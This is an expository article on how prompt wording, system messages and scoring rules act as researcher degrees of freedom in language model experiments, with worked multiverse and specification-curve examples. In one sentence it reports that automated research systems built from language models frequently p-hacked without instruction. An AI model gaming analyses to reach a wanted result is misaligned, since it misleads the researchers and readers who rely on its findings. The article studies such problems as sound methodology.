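# Prompt choice as a researcher degree of freedom in language model experiments

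## How the choice of prompt can decide a result

A prompt is the text that someone gives a language model to reply to. Researchers now test these models much as psychologists test people. They give a model questions or situations, record its replies, and infer a disposition, which is a tendency across situations, such as leaning left, flattering users or resisting shutdown. But the replies depend on the prompt as well as the model, and the researcher could nearly always have written a different prompt with equally good reason. The prompt is therefore a researcher degree of freedom, which is any choice in designing, analysing or reporting a study that the researcher could defensibly have made differently and that can change the result.

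### One question, 432 experiments

In a hypothetical experiment, a researcher wants to know whether model M takes more risks than model N. The researcher plans to ask each model a thousand times to choose between $50 for certain and a coin flip for $110. The model that picks the flip more often counts as the bigger risk-taker. Even this seemingly simple design requires the researcher to make several decisions before collecting any replies.

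A researcher can word a question about risk in several ways. The prompt might request the model's own pick ("Which would you choose?") or its advice ("Which should a person choose?"), or present the money as a pension fund's investment. If the claim is simply that model M takes more risks, these wordings are equivalent ways to test it, and a true claim should hold under each. An instruction to play a reckless gambler is not equivalent, because the replies would mostly reflect how well each model plays a part. People can reasonably disagree about which wordings are equivalent. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) counts prompts as measuring the same thing only if they share the task, the inserted content, the answer format, the amount of reasoning and the method of scoring.

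The researcher also chooses the system message, the instructions that a developer or operator usually places before the user's text to set the model's role or rules. It could be empty, contain a stock line about being a helpful assistant, or tell the model to act as a financial adviser. Another choice is the answer format, which includes both the form the reply must take (a letter, a rating from 1 to 10, free text) and the rule for turning the reply into data.

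Even a routine decision like how to treat non-answers (refusals, evasions and unreadable replies) can reverse the finding. Suppose M takes the flip 420 times, takes the sure money 280 times, and replies 300 times that an AI has no use for money. N always answers, and chooses each option 500 times. If the researcher drops the non-answers, M gambles 60% of the time and N 50%, so M is bolder. If the researcher counts them as not gambling, M's figure falls to 42%, which makes it more cautious than N. Both differences are statistically significant.

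Messing tested models on multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a standard test of knowledge, using four prompt variants. Accuracy ranged from 83.9% to 85.3%, and all prompt-related effects together accounted for 2.7% of the variance in the final estimate. A fifth variant left out the instruction to answer with a letter, and many replies broke off early. Messing excluded that variant because it broke the rule about answer formats. If he had kept it and marked the incomplete replies as wrong, the prompt's share of the variance would have been 70%.

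Finally, the model name "M" probably refers to a product line with several versions, each with settings for how long it reasons and how randomly it chooses words.

A specification is one complete combination of such choices. Four wordings, three system messages, three answer formats and three rules for non-answers give 108 specifications, and two versions each of M and N bring the number to 432. This count is still modest, since *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) lists about thirty kinds of choice in experiments of this sort, including memory settings, the order of instructions and the policy for retrying failed calls. Researchers have no accepted rule for choosing among specifications. According to *Validating LLMs in social science* (2026), researchers who use language models as instruments justify their prompts by following the guidelines written for human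 annotators, borrowing from earlier papers, or trying out a few candidates. Trying out candidates finds only the best of the few the researcher thought of, even though it sounds the most rigorous of the three.

### Why honest researchers are not immune

Psychologists encountered this problem well before anyone was prompting chatbots. *False-Positive Psychology* (Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn, 2011) introduced the term "researcher degrees of freedom" and used simulations to measure how much they increase false positives. The simulations generated random data with no real effect, with 20 observations in each of two groups, and counted how often at least one of the available analyses was significant at the 5% level. A single fixed test gives a false positive in 5% of samples. The rate rose to 9.5% when a researcher could report either of two related outcome measures or their average, and to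 7.7% when a researcher could add ten observations per group if the first test was not significant. It was 11.7% with the option of controlling for gender and 12.6% with the option of dropping one of three conditions. With all four options available, the rate was 60.7%.

They also demonstrated this in a real experiment. Twenty undergraduates listened to either the Beatles' "When I'm Sixty-Four" or a control song and then gave their dates of birth. After adjustment for the age of each participant's father, those who had heard the Beatles were nearly a year and a half younger (p = 0.040). The statistics were legitimate, but the first account of the result left out the other analyses that were available.

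Simmons and colleagues attribute this behaviour to ambiguity about the right decision, combined with a wish to find something, and say it is "not the by-product of malicious intent". As evidence of the ambiguity, they cite roughly 30 articles on reaction times that differed on which responses were "too slow". Some used cut-offs ranging from 1,000 to 5,000 milliseconds, while others used standard deviations or percentages. Each of these rules is justifiable, so none is clearly the right one, and a researcher looking at M's 300 refusals faces the same ambiguity.

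Gelman and Loken (2013) argue in *The garden of forking paths* that a researcher can have a multiple comparisons problem even after running only one analysis. Let y be the data, φ all the choices of coding, exclusion and comparison, and T the test. A researcher who fixes every choice beforehand computes T(y; φ). A researcher who goes fishing computes the test under many values of φ and reports the best result. Gelman and Loken think most researchers do something in between: they compute a single test, T(y; φ(y)), whose details depend on how the data turned out. The multiple comparisons come from the forking paths, which are the many studies a researcher might have run or reported had the data looked different.

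Their own example is a study of whether Democrats do better on a maths test about health care and Republicans on one about the military. An effect only among men would fit the theory, because men might be more ideological, but so would an effect only among women, who might be more sensitive to context. The risk experiment has the same problem. When M refuses some gambles, the researcher reasonably drops the refusals because they aren't choices, and reports that M is bolder. If N had refused instead, the same researcher might just as reasonably have counted the refusals as cautious choices, and again reported that M is bolder. Even though the researcher runs only one analysis, the p-value depends on what they would have done with different data, because it is a probability over all the data that could have occurred. In *The problems with p-values are not just with p-values* (2016), a comment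 on the American Statistical Association's guidance, Gelman repeated that knowing how many analyses someone ran is not enough.

Gelman and Loken came to regret the terms "fishing" and "p-hacking" because researchers who know they tried only one analysis take them as an accusation and conclude that the problem doesn't apply to them.

The newer word "prompt-hacking" has the same drawback. Kosch and Feger (2025), in *Prompt-Hacking*, define it as "the strategic tweaking of prompts to elicit desirable outputs", and add a second term, PARKing, for adjusting prompts until they give an outcome the researcher already had in mind. They allow that people may do this inadvertently. Their paper is an opinion piece without an experiment, and it mostly advises against using language models to analyse data. That advice doesn't help someone who studies the models themselves, because finding out whether M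 takes risks requires prompting M. The concept still applies, although "strategic" is probably the wrong word for the common case. A researcher repairs a first prompt because it gives muddled replies, then stops when the second gives clear replies in the expected direction. The researcher hasn't cheated, but has scrutinised the prompt with unwelcome results more closely than the one with welcome results.

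### Chance findings and local effects

Trying many prompts and keeping the best can mislead in two quite different ways, and they call for different remedies.

The familiar one is luck. Suppose that M and N do not differ under any wording. If a researcher runs k independent tests, each at significance level a, the probability of at least one false positive is

1 − (1 − a)^k.

If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false positive at the usual 5% level is 23% for five wordings, 40% for ten and 64% for twenty. Positive correlation between the tests lowers this chance. In the simulation with two outcome measures, three related tests gave 9.5%, compared with the 14.3% expected from three independent ones. Prompt variants usually share the same models and scenarios, so 64% is better read as an upper limit for twenty variants than as an estimate.

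Rerunning the winning prompt on fresh samples is an easy way to check whether its result was due to luck. A false positive will be significant again in only about one case in twenty.

The other mechanism is selection among effects that are real but local, and rerunning does nothing about it. Suppose now that M truly gambles more than N under some wordings and truly gambles less under others. Call the standard deviation of the true effect across equivalent wordings the between-prompt spread, t. If the true effects follow a roughly normal distribution around a mean m, the largest of k of them will on average be

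m + c·t,

where c is the expected maximum of k draws from a standard normal distribution: about 1.16 for five draws, 1.54 for ten and 1.87 for twenty. Let the mean be zero, so that overall neither model is the bolder, and let t be 8 percentage points. The best of twenty wordings will then show M ahead by about 15 points.

Collecting more data with the same prompt will not remove the 15-point difference. With 1,000 offers per model, the standard error of the difference is about 2.2 points. With 100,000, it is about 0.2 points, which puts the difference more than sixty standard errors from zero. M really does gamble more under that prompt. The mistake is to conclude from this that M takes more risks in general.

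Messing gives the same expression for the gain from picking the best of k, with the standard deviation of all the noise in the measuring process in place of t, and applies it to Chatbot Arena, a site that ranks models by people's votes between pairs of answers. Before the launch of Llama 4 its developer had tested 27 private variants there and published only the top score. From a sample with a median of 163 matches per model, Messing estimates that picking the best of 27 is worth 45 rating points under human voting, and 56 if a single language model with a single prompt replaces the voters. At 3,464 votes per model, he projects that the gain under human voting falls to 10 points, while the gain under the single judge and prompt falls only to 41. Votes average out the luck and leave the quirks of the judge and its prompt where they were. (In this case the choice of judge mattered more than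 the wording.)

A study with just one prompt and no selection at all has a milder form of the disease. Reduced to the terms that matter here, Messing's formula for the variance of an estimate that averages over V wordings, with R replies to each, is

t²/V + s²/(V·R),

where s² is the variance of a single reply. Raising R shrinks only the second term. With one wording and a t of 8, the estimate stays uncertain by 8 points however many replies come in, but the usual confidence interval counts only the second term and keeps getting narrower. So it gets worse with more data. In the Chatbot Arena simulations, nominal 95% intervals from one judge and one prompt covered the truth reasonably often at 100 matches and only 78% of the time at 2,000. Twenty wordings would cut the 8 points to 1.8.

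In *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026) asked models whether each of 100 peer reviews was human-written or AI-generated. The reviews dated from 2020, before such models were available to the public, so every "AI" label was presumably a mistake. Claude Sonnet 4.6, released in February 2026, labelled none of the reviews as AI-generated in eight set-ups that showed it one review at a time, but labelled 11% to 13% as AI-generated in the three that showed it ten at once. Sampling noise is unlikely to explain this difference. A researcher who sent the reviews in batches, perhaps to save money, could have reported that about a tenth of peer reviews were AI-generated, and anyone who reran the code would have reached the same conclusion.

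Thomas and colleagues point out that a hacked result can look reproducible, because the reported configuration may well give similar outputs every time. The batched reviews suggest that this should worry people more than Kosch and Feger's concern that small changes of prompt make findings nearly impossible to replicate.

### Why these experiments are exposed

Every empirical field has forking paths, but Vaccaro argues that the problem is unusually bad in language model experiments because there are many paths and trying each one takes almost no time or money. A researcher can test another prompt specification in seconds for a few cents. Psychologists also have many choices, but each new version of a study requires recruiting and paying participants and getting ethics approval, which limits how many versions they try. Ordinary machine-learning benchmarks are cheap to rerun, but their fixed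 test sets and standard scores leave researchers less to choose.

Researchers also write their own prompts for each experiment. Someone who wants to measure risk-taking writes a new prompt to do it, so there is no held-out test set and no standard version whose absence a reviewer might notice. Readers also cannot see the discarded attempts. A paper may report results from GPT-4 without mentioning that the researchers also tried Claude and Gemini, or present one prompt without the dozens that came before it. Publishing the code does not fix this, because it only lets others reproduce the version the researchers kept.

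Automated systems may also do this search on their own. Thomas and colleagues cite two studies in which research systems built from several language models frequently p-hacked without being told to.

A hidden search costs only cents, and for the same money a researcher could run every defensible specification and report them all (a multiverse analysis), or publish a plan before collecting any data and then carry it out in a fresh run (preregistration).

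### How large is the spread?

Everything in the second mechanism hangs on t, and the evidence on its size is mixed.

In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) changed only formatting details such as separators, spacing and capital letters. They found accuracy gaps of up to 76 percentage points between equivalent formats on LLaMA-2-13B, an open model of that year. They also compared this model with the larger LLaMA-2-70B. When one model led by at least two percentage points under one format, a different format put the other ahead by at least two points about 14% of the time.

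Some of the prompt sensitivity reported in those years came from the scoring. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) tested seven somewhat later models under 12 prompt templates. When they scored Google's Gemma-2 on one set of science questions by the probabilities it assigned to the answer options, its accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% across templates, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When a second language model judged whether the replies were right, the standard deviation was half a point. This suggests that the model was less sensitive to the prompt than the first method implied, but the result still depended on the researcher's choices, because the scoring rule is part of the answer format. The formatting problem has not gone away either. *A Single Character can Make or Break Your LLM Evals* (2025) reports shifts of 30 points in accuracy from changing the separator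 between the examples in a prompt, and *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) still describes prompt sensitivity as well documented.

The steadiness that Hua and colleagues found may not carry over well to dispositions. Their questions had right answers, and training pushes a model towards the right answer under any wording. A question about risk or politics has no right answer to keep the model's responses steady. Labelling opinions seems to fall between these cases. In *Two Wrongs, No Right* (2026), a Mistral model sorted texts by their stance on abortion. It classed 37.1% as against when the prompt stressed safety and 53.9% when the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning. Both prompts were reasonable choices, but both figures were below the 67.5% given by the reference labels.

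The effect of prompt wording can also be close to zero. Messing had three language models judge the safety of other models' answers, and the wording of the judges' prompt by itself accounted for less than 0.5% of the variance. The only way to know how large the effect is for a given question is to measure it, which takes more than one reply per wording. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) points out that with a single reply to each prompt, ordinary sampling noise is counted as an effect of the prompt, so the spread across prompts looks larger than it is.

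A large spread does not by itself invalidate a finding. If t is still 8 points and M gambles more than N by 20 points on average, about 99% of equivalent wordings will put M ahead, most of them by roughly 4 to 36 points. A finding survives in direction if nearly all equivalent specifications agree on its sign, and in size if their magnitudes are also similar. This one survives only in direction. If the average is 5 points instead, about one wording in four puts N ahead, and the finding survives in neither sense.

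## How multiverse and specification-curve analyses work

A single specification cannot show whether a finding's direction or size holds under other specifications. Testing this requires a multiverse analysis or the closely related specification-curve analysis, in which researchers also plot the estimates in order of size and test them jointly. Steegen and colleagues introduced multiverse analysis under that name in 2016. Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson, who also wrote *False-Positive Psychology*, introduced specification-curve analysis in *Specification Curve* (2015). In *Multicurious* (2026), a practical guide for several disciplines, Short, Breznau and colleagues recommend "multiverse analysis" as the name for the whole family.

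### From a list of choices to a curve

Simonsohn and colleagues demonstrate the method on a study which claimed that hurricanes with feminine names kill more people, supposedly because people take them less seriously and prepare less. They list five decisions involved in testing this hypothesis: which storms to include, how to score the femininity of a name, what to control for, which regression model to fit, and whether to look for the effect in all storms or mainly in destructive ones. They write down the reasonable alternatives for each decision and form every combination. They then remove combinations that are invalid or redundant, such as those that differ only in taking the logarithm of x + 1 or of x + 1.1, which leaves 1,728 specifications.

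The same steps work for prompts, with some differences. A system message that demands one-letter replies and a free-text answer format are each valid alone, but not together. For this reason Short and colleagues advise judging whole combinations as well as individual options, and recording why each combination was rejected. Redundancy is harder to judge, because changes as small as a different separator have moved some models' scores by 30 points, even though the prompts look redundant to a person.

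If the set is too large to run in full, a random subset will do. Simonsohn and colleagues suggest a few thousand specifications, which take little computing when each one is another regression on the same file. With prompts, each specification needs its own replies, so on a fixed budget, more specifications mean fewer replies for each. For a fixed total of V·R replies, increasing the number of wordings V lowers the variance, t²/V + s²/(V·R), because the first term shrinks and the second doesn't change. But each wording still needs enough replies to distinguish its effect from noise.

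Linde, Sun and colleagues (2026) point out in *Making Uncertainty Visible* that published reports usually leave out specifications on which the computation broke down, and they count revealing these as a benefit of a multiverse. Similarly, a prompt that makes a model refuse every question belongs in the report as a failed specification.

A specification-curve plot has two panels. The upper panel shows a dot for each estimate, sorted from lowest to highest. Below each dot, marks in the lower panel show which option the specification used for each decision. If the marks for one option bunch at one end, that option raises or lowers the estimate.

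In the hurricane study, the estimated effect of a feminine name ranged from 1 fewer death to 12 more. All but 24 of the 1,728 estimates were positive, but only 37 were statistically significant. Four letters had criticized the original paper, each arguing for a different analysis in which the effect was not significant. Simonsohn and colleagues note that nearly 1,700 of the analyses could have supported such a letter, and 37 could have supported a letter defending the paper.

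### The joint test

In the hurricane analysis, 1,704 of 1,728 estimates fall on the same side of zero, but all of them come from the same ninety or so storms. If the storms with feminine names happened to be deadlier by chance, nearly every specification would give an estimate in the same direction. A joint test estimates how often a set of results this lopsided, or this strong, would occur if names had no effect.

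No formula gives the curve to expect when the effect is zero, because the specifications overlap in complicated ways, so Simonsohn and colleagues estimate it by shuffling. They randomly reassign the storms' names and leave the rest of the data unchanged, which removes any link between name and deaths. They then run all 1,728 specifications on the shuffled data, record a summary of the resulting curve, and repeat the process 500 times. The p-value is the fraction of the 500 summaries at least as extreme as the one from the real data. The real data gave 37 significant results, and 425 of the 500 shuffled datasets gave at least that many, so p = 0.85. Nearly all specifications on the real data agreed on the sign of the effect, but this was not unusual either (p = 0.156).

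Their other example shows even more clearly that agreement across specifications can be weak evidence. In a field experiment on hiring, researchers had sent employers fictitious résumés under randomly assigned names. Résumés with distinctively Black names received fewer calls in all 90 specifications, but the p-value for this agreement was 0.125 because the specifications also tended to agree in shuffled datasets. The evidence for discrimination came from the size of the effect. The median estimate was 3.1 percentage points fewer calls, and none of the 500 shuffled datasets produced a median that large (p < 0.002).

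The summaries in the 2015 paper were the median estimate, the share of estimates with the more common sign, and the share that were also significant. The published version, Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson (2020), in *Specification curve analysis*, has a slightly different set, which a tutorial for the statistics program Stata, also titled *Specification Curve Analysis*, lists as follows:

- the median effect across all specifications;
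- the share of specifications with a significant effect in the predicted direction;
- the average Z, where Z is an estimate divided by its standard error.

Of the three statistics, only the median indicates the size of the effect, because it is in the effect's units. Unlike the average Z, the share of significant results treats a result that barely reaches significance the same as one far beyond it.

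Shuffling works when chance assigned the labels, or when the labels would be interchangeable if there were no effect. For other data, researchers can subtract the estimated effect and resample the adjusted data. In a simulation in the 2020 paper's supplement, the data had no real effect and the regression model was wrong for them, so each of five specifications gave a false positive more than 40% of the time. With resampling, all three joint statistics gave false positives at or just above the intended 5%.

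The joint test is also the easiest step to skip. When the Stata tutorial was published, none of the six software packages it listed could run the test.

### Twenty-four versions of the risk experiment

Suppose a researcher returns to the claim that model M takes more risks than model N when choosing between $50 for certain and a coin flip for $110. The researcher words the choice in four ways: as the model's own choice, a contestant's choice on a game show, advice to a person, and an investment by a pension fund. The system message is either absent or a stock line about being a helpful assistant. The model answers with a letter, a rating from 1 to 10 (where 6 or more counts as taking the flip), or free text that a second model classifies. That makes 4 × 2 × 3 = 24 specifications. Each model receives 1,000 offers under each specification, for a total of 48,000 replies.

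The invented results below are M's rate of gambling minus N's, in percentage points. Each has a standard error of about 2.2, so an estimate of 5 or more is statistically significant when tested alone.

| Wording | Letter, no system message | Letter, stock line | Rating, no system message | Rating, stock line | Free text, no system message | Free text, stock line | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
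| Own choice | 27 | 23 | 10 | 12 | 23 | 19 | 19 |
| Game show | 17 | 17 | 13 | 9 | 18 | 16 | 15 |
| Advice | 17 | 13 | 9 | 5 | 7 | 9 | 10 |
| Pension fund | 7 | 7 | 0 | −2 | 8 | 4 | 4 |

Sorted by size, the estimates rise fairly steadily from −2 to 27, with a median of 11 and a mean of 12. In the lower panel of the plot, the marks for the pension-fund wording would bunch at the left, since that wording gave the three lowest estimates. The own-choice wording gave the four highest. The marks for the two system messages would be scattered along the whole curve.

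For the joint test, the researcher takes the 2,000 replies from each specification, randomly relabels 1,000 as M and 1,000 as N, and recalculates the difference. The 24 differences form one curve under the null hypothesis. Over many repetitions, the median would stay within about 1.1 points of zero 95% of the time, while the real median is 11. On average, fewer than one of the 24 specifications would be significant in the predicted direction, compared with 21 in the real data. The average Z would nearly always lie between −0.4 and 0.4, while the real one is about 5.4. The researcher can easily reject the null hypothesis on all three statistics.

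Rejecting the null hypothesis shows only that M and N differ under at least one of the 24 specifications, and with this many replies even a median difference of 2 points would have been enough to reject it. The test also does not account for wordings the researcher left out. A rough way to include them is to treat the four wording means (19, 15, 10 and 4) as a sample from all equivalent wordings. Their standard deviation is 6.5, so the standard error of the overall mean is 6.5/√4, or about 3.2 points. With only four wordings, the 95% interval runs from about 2 to 22 points, and more replies to the same prompts would hardly narrow it.

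The researcher can also work out which choice matters most, by dividing the variance among the choices. The usual measure is eta squared (η²), the share of the total variation in the estimates that goes with one choice:

η² = (sum of squares for the choice) / (total sum of squares).

The total is the sum of the squared distances of all 24 estimates from their mean of 12, or 1,220. For the wordings, the researcher replaces each estimate with the mean for its wording and repeats the calculation. Each wording has six estimates, so the sum is 6 × (7² + 3² + 2² + 8²) = 756, and η² is 756/1,220, or 62%. The answer format accounts for 28%, because ratings gave smaller differences (7 points on average) than free text (13) or letters (16). The system message accounts for 2%. The remaining 8.5% combines sampling noise and interactions, where the effect of one choice depends on another. In this example,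 noise alone would produce most of it.

These percentages depend on which options are on the list. Without the pension-fund wording, the share for wording falls from 62% to 39%, and the answer format becomes the choice with the largest share, at 43%.

M gambled more than N in 22 of the 24 specifications, and the two exceptions are too close to zero to count against the direction of the finding. The size of the difference is not robust, since only half of the estimates lie within 5 points of the median. A researcher who had run just one of these specifications could have reported that M is far more reckless than N, or that the two are about the same.

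Analysts working with the same data often disagree about the conclusion or the size of the effect. In *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences*, Aczel, Szaszi and Clelland (2026) gave the data from 100 published studies to independent analysts, at least five per study. Of the 504 reanalyses, 74% reached the original conclusion, 24% found no effect or were inconclusive, and 2% found the opposite. But only 34% of the effect sizes were within 0.05 standard deviations of the original, and 57% were within 0.20.

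### New prompts collect new data

The hurricane researchers analysed one dataset in 1,728 ways. Some choices in a language model experiment also reuse the same data. For example, researchers can apply three different rules for non-answers to one set of replies. But changing the wording, system message or model requires new replies, so most of a prompt multiverse is a set of small experiments. Researchers have already run some large prompt multiverses, including an anchoring experiment with 2,430 specifications and a specification curve over prompts for survey items.

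In the résumé data, agreement among 90 specifications was weak evidence because they all shared the same sampling noise. The 24 specifications for M and N each have their own sampling noise, so chance would almost never put 22 of them on the same side of zero. The researcher must also shuffle separately for specifications with separate replies, and use the same shuffle for those that score the same replies differently.

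Collecting fresh data for each specification also adds noise to the curve. Even if prompts made no difference, the 24 estimates would have a standard deviation of about 2.2 points. The observed standard deviation is 7.3, and subtracting the noise (as variances, 53 − 5 = 48) leaves a real spread of about 6.9 points. With only 50 replies per specification, the curve would look steep even if prompts made no difference.

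Varying the prompt is probably most similar to varying the stimuli in a psychology experiment. In 2018, Baribault and colleagues proposed a design of this sort, called a "metastudy", in which the researcher randomises many incidental features of an experiment at once, then checks whether the effect holds across them. A classical multiverse analyses the same record of how people or storms behaved in different ways. Changing the prompt can change the behaviour itself, as when M behaves differently because the money belongs to a pension fund. If two analyses of the same storms disagree, we are uncertain about a single answer, but a difference between two prompts may be a fact about the model that is worth reporting in itself.

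### Which wordings are equivalent?

Everything so far assumes that the specifications test the same claim. Del Giudice and Gangestad (2021), in *A Traveler's Guide to the Multiverse*, argue that published multiverses have rarely justified this assumption, and they describe three ways it can be false. One option may measure the same thing less well than another, as when a model's ratings track its choices poorly. It may target a different effect, as when a prompt asks what M advises, which is arguably not what M would do. Or it may be less precise, for instance because half of the free-text replies are unreadable.

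Their remedy is to sort the options before running anything. Options that should be practically interchangeable go into the same multiverse. If one option is clearly better than another, the researcher leaves out the worse one. If it is unclear whether one is better, the researcher should run separate analyses and treat them as exploratory. The pension-fund wording seems to belong in this last group, because investing other people's retirement money calls for a caution that a game show doesn't. Without that wording, M gambles more in all 18 remaining specifications, by 5 to 27 points. Excluding it therefore strengthens the conclusion about the direction of the effect, but the size of the effect is still not robust.

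Short and colleagues build on this by separating defensible specifications from equivalent ones. A specification is defensible if it would pass peer review as the only one in a paper. The share of correct answers and d′ (a measure of sensitivity that corrects for bias) are both defensible ways to score a memory test, but they measure different things, so they are not equivalent. A researcher who wants to know why a literature is contradictory should include every defensible specification, because other researchers will have used them. Testing a single claim requires equivalent specifications, which for M and N means deciding beforehand whether "takes more risks" covers advice and pension funds.

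Rohrer, Hullman and Gelman, in *What's a multiverse good for anyway?*, find these distinctions sensible in theory but doubt that they will resolve much in practice. Social scientists are often unsure whether two analyses are equivalent, so uncertain cases may be the most common. At worst, a researcher may decide which analyses are equivalent based on whether they support the result.

Independent raters could partly solve this problem by judging which prompts are equivalent without seeing any results. Heyman and colleagues published a tutorial in 2025 on using raters to judge which specifications are equivalent. Testing the wordings could also help, as Short and colleagues allow, provided the test does not use the effect in dispute. Keeping only the prompts that give similar differences between M and N would guarantee that the finding survives. A researcher could instead offer each model a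 choice between $50 for certain and a coin flip for $40, and drop any wording under which the models often choose the flip, since they have probably misread the offer.

### Burying an effect, and drawing the boundary

Even a few poor options can weaken most of a multiverse, because each one is combined with every option for the other decisions. Suppose there are five decisions with two options each, and one option is clearly better in every case. Only one of the 32 combinations (3%) is then fully justified.

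Del Giudice and Gangestad illustrate this with simulated data from 300 people, in which inflammation raises depression by 0.20 standard deviations. They combined 19 ways of measuring inflammation with 16 sets of control variables and 4 rules for outliers, which gave 1,216 specifications. The median effect was 0.01, and only 27% of the estimates were significant, some of them in the wrong direction. A reader would conclude that there was no effect. Much of the error came from controlling for fatigue. In the simulation, inflammation and depression both cause fatigue, so adjusting for it biased the estimate downwards. After vetting each decision, they kept 12 specifications, in two sets of six that reflected different assumptions about fatigue.

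This is a real danger for prompts because padding takes so little effort. A researcher can ask a language model for 500 paraphrases of a question and run them all in an afternoon. If a fifth of them garble the odds, M and N may look alike under those, and the median will drift towards zero. Padding can also make a sound finding look unstable. Rohrer and colleagues recount a dispute in political science in which a critic reanalysed a very large multiverse and traced much of its variability to models that did not address the research question. So a steep curve isn't always evidence against a finding, and anyone who uses one to debunk a claim should also have to defend the wordings.

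Pruning has its own problem because the author chooses what to cut. Linde and colleagues favour small multiverses built from the most important decisions, partly to limit computation, but concede that choosing those decisions is itself a researcher degree of freedom, and recommend preregistering the choice. Rohrer and colleagues give an example of what can happen without preregistration. One team ran a specification curve on teenagers' well-being and their use of digital technology, and concluded that any association was small. Another team disputed some of the decisions, ran its own curve on the same datasets, and found a substantial negative association for girls who used social media.

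Simonsohn and colleagues accept that no method can remove judgement from the choice of specifications. They write that "only an expert, not an algorithm" can identify the valid ones, and experts will differ. They argue that selecting a whole family of analyses is still harder to hide than selecting one. Comparing two published curves also shows why researchers disagree. If they included different specifications, they disagree about theory or measurement, and more runs won't help. If they included the same specifications but highlighted different results, the curve resolves the disagreement. This seems right, and it applies well to prompts because anyone can read a list of wordings and object to one of them.

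Readers find it harder to object to options that an analysis leaves out. In *ForkSCOPE*, Balaji, Yeltekin and Zheng (2026) argue that a list of decisions fixed in advance can miss real choices and so understate the uncertainty. They cite a study in which AI systems analysed the same data many times, and about a third of the 1,120 decisions recovered from those analyses fell outside the categories prepared for them. They also cite a project with many human teams, in which the decisions the organisers had identified explained only 2.6% of the variance in results and 95.2% remained unexplained. An eta squared of 62% for wording is a share of only the variation that the researcher thought to create.

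### Why the share is not a probability

M gambled more in 92% of the specifications, but that percentage depends on which specifications the researcher included. Reading it as a 92% chance that M takes more risks is what Rohrer and colleagues, following a survey of multiverse plots, call the "illusion of probability". Suppose the researcher adds three more wordings about cautious institutions (a charity's endowment, a family trust, a school's savings), and all three give exactly the same results as the pension fund. With the resulting 42 specifications, the share favouring M drops from 92% to 81% and the median from 11 points to 7, although neither model has changed.

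Short and colleagues instead recommend a "possibilistic" reading, in which every result from a justified specification is a possible answer, however rarely it occurs. For M and N, this means reporting that the difference could be anything from −2 to 27 points. The reading is hard to fault in principle, but it makes the conclusion depend entirely on the extremes, which a single bad wording can set. Rohrer and colleagues call it "typically unattractive" and don't blame readers for preferring the probabilistic reading.

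Probability applies more readily to prompts than to a classical multiverse, because a researcher can draw wordings at random from a defined pool, such as paraphrases by fifty people who saw only the claim. The share of sampled wordings that favour M then estimates the proportion of the pool under which M gambles more, but not the probability that the claim is true. A multilevel model, which estimates the average effect and the spread across wordings together, makes better use of such a sample than counting does. Rohrer and colleagues think multiverse analysis ultimately leads towards this kind of model.

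### What a multiverse is good for

Rohrer, Hullman and Gelman, who wrote *What's a multiverse good for anyway?*, came to the method with different aims. Gelman co-wrote the 2016 paper, which criticized a published study of how women's fertility and relationship status relate to their politics by showing how many other analyses the researchers might reasonably have run. Rohrer had used a specification curve to persuade, by showing that birth order makes no significant difference to nearly all of the personality traits examined, under the vast majority of specifications. Hullman has worked on software that helps readers judge which specifications are justified.

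They are comfortable using the multiverse for reflection and critique. They think it can persuade readers only when the results are fairly uniform and readers accept the specifications. They are most wary of using it to find the right answer when nobody knows how to analyse the data, because the number of analyses can give a false sense of certainty and cannot make up for a missing theory. The multiverses in the 2016 paper had between 120 and 210 specifications. Most others were expected to be smaller, but some now contain billions. They compare the method to the textbook standard error of a proportion, which ignores dropout, misclassification and much else but is still a useful baseline "as long as you don't take it too seriously".

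With prompts, a multiverse analysis needs the fewest assumptions when it is used to criticize a published finding. A researcher can show that the finding reverses with just one wording its authors would have accepted and enough replies to rule out chance, whereas showing that it survives takes a defensible pool of wordings and a fair sample from it. Short and colleagues recommend that researchers decide at the outset whether to measure how much the results vary, find out which choices cause the variation, or draw a conclusion about the effect itself. The 24 specifications for M and N are enough to show that the results vary and that wording and answer format account for most of the variation, but four wordings are too few to draw a conclusion about the size of the effect.

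## Anchoring: 2,430 versions of one experiment

Anchoring is the tendency of an irrelevant number to pull a later estimate towards it. *What have I just done?*, a paper on how anchors affect people's judgements of their own recent behaviour, gives a standard example. People who first say whether the Mississippi is longer or shorter than 2,000 miles then give larger estimates of its length than people who first compare it with 70 miles. Researchers have run many such experiments on language models and reached different conclusions. Vaccaro ran one anchoring experiment under 2,430 specifications to show how easily conclusions can differ.

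### The anchoring index

The usual measure goes back to 1995, when Jacowitz and Kahneman, in *Measures of Anchoring in Estimation Tasks*, described a method for comparing anchoring across questions. A calibration group first estimates each quantity without an anchor. The researchers set the low anchor at the 15th percentile of those estimates and the high anchor at the 85th. New participants then say whether the true value is above or below one of the anchors, and give their own estimate. The anchoring index is

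(median after high anchor − median after low anchor) / (high anchor − low anchor).

Suppose a model's median estimate for the Mississippi is 1,365 miles after the 2,000-mile anchor and 400 miles after the 70-mile anchor. The index is then 965/1,930, or 0.5. An index of 0 means the anchors made no difference, and an index of 1 means the estimates were as far apart as the anchors. A negative index means reverse anchoring, where the higher anchor leads to the lower estimate. Vaccaro puts the typical human range at 0.3 to 0.6.

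A model that has learned the river's length will give the same figure after either anchor and score 0. Jhang (2026) points out in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* that this may be reasonable. A low index can reflect knowledge of the answer as well as resistance to anchors.

### Six choices

Vaccaro combined every option for six choices:

- nine models from three families (Google's Gemini, OpenAI's models and Meta's Llama);
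- three system messages (a human-like persona, an incentive, or none);
- three anchor distances (low, medium and high);
- three ways of delivering the anchor (comparative, embedded and incidental);
- five estimation questions;
- two rules for outliers (include or exclude).

Multiplying these gives 9 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 5 × 2 = 2,430 specifications. The outlier rule only changes how a researcher scores existing replies, so the experiment needs 1,215 sets of replies, each scored twice. The text of the 2026 paper identifies the models by family but not by version.

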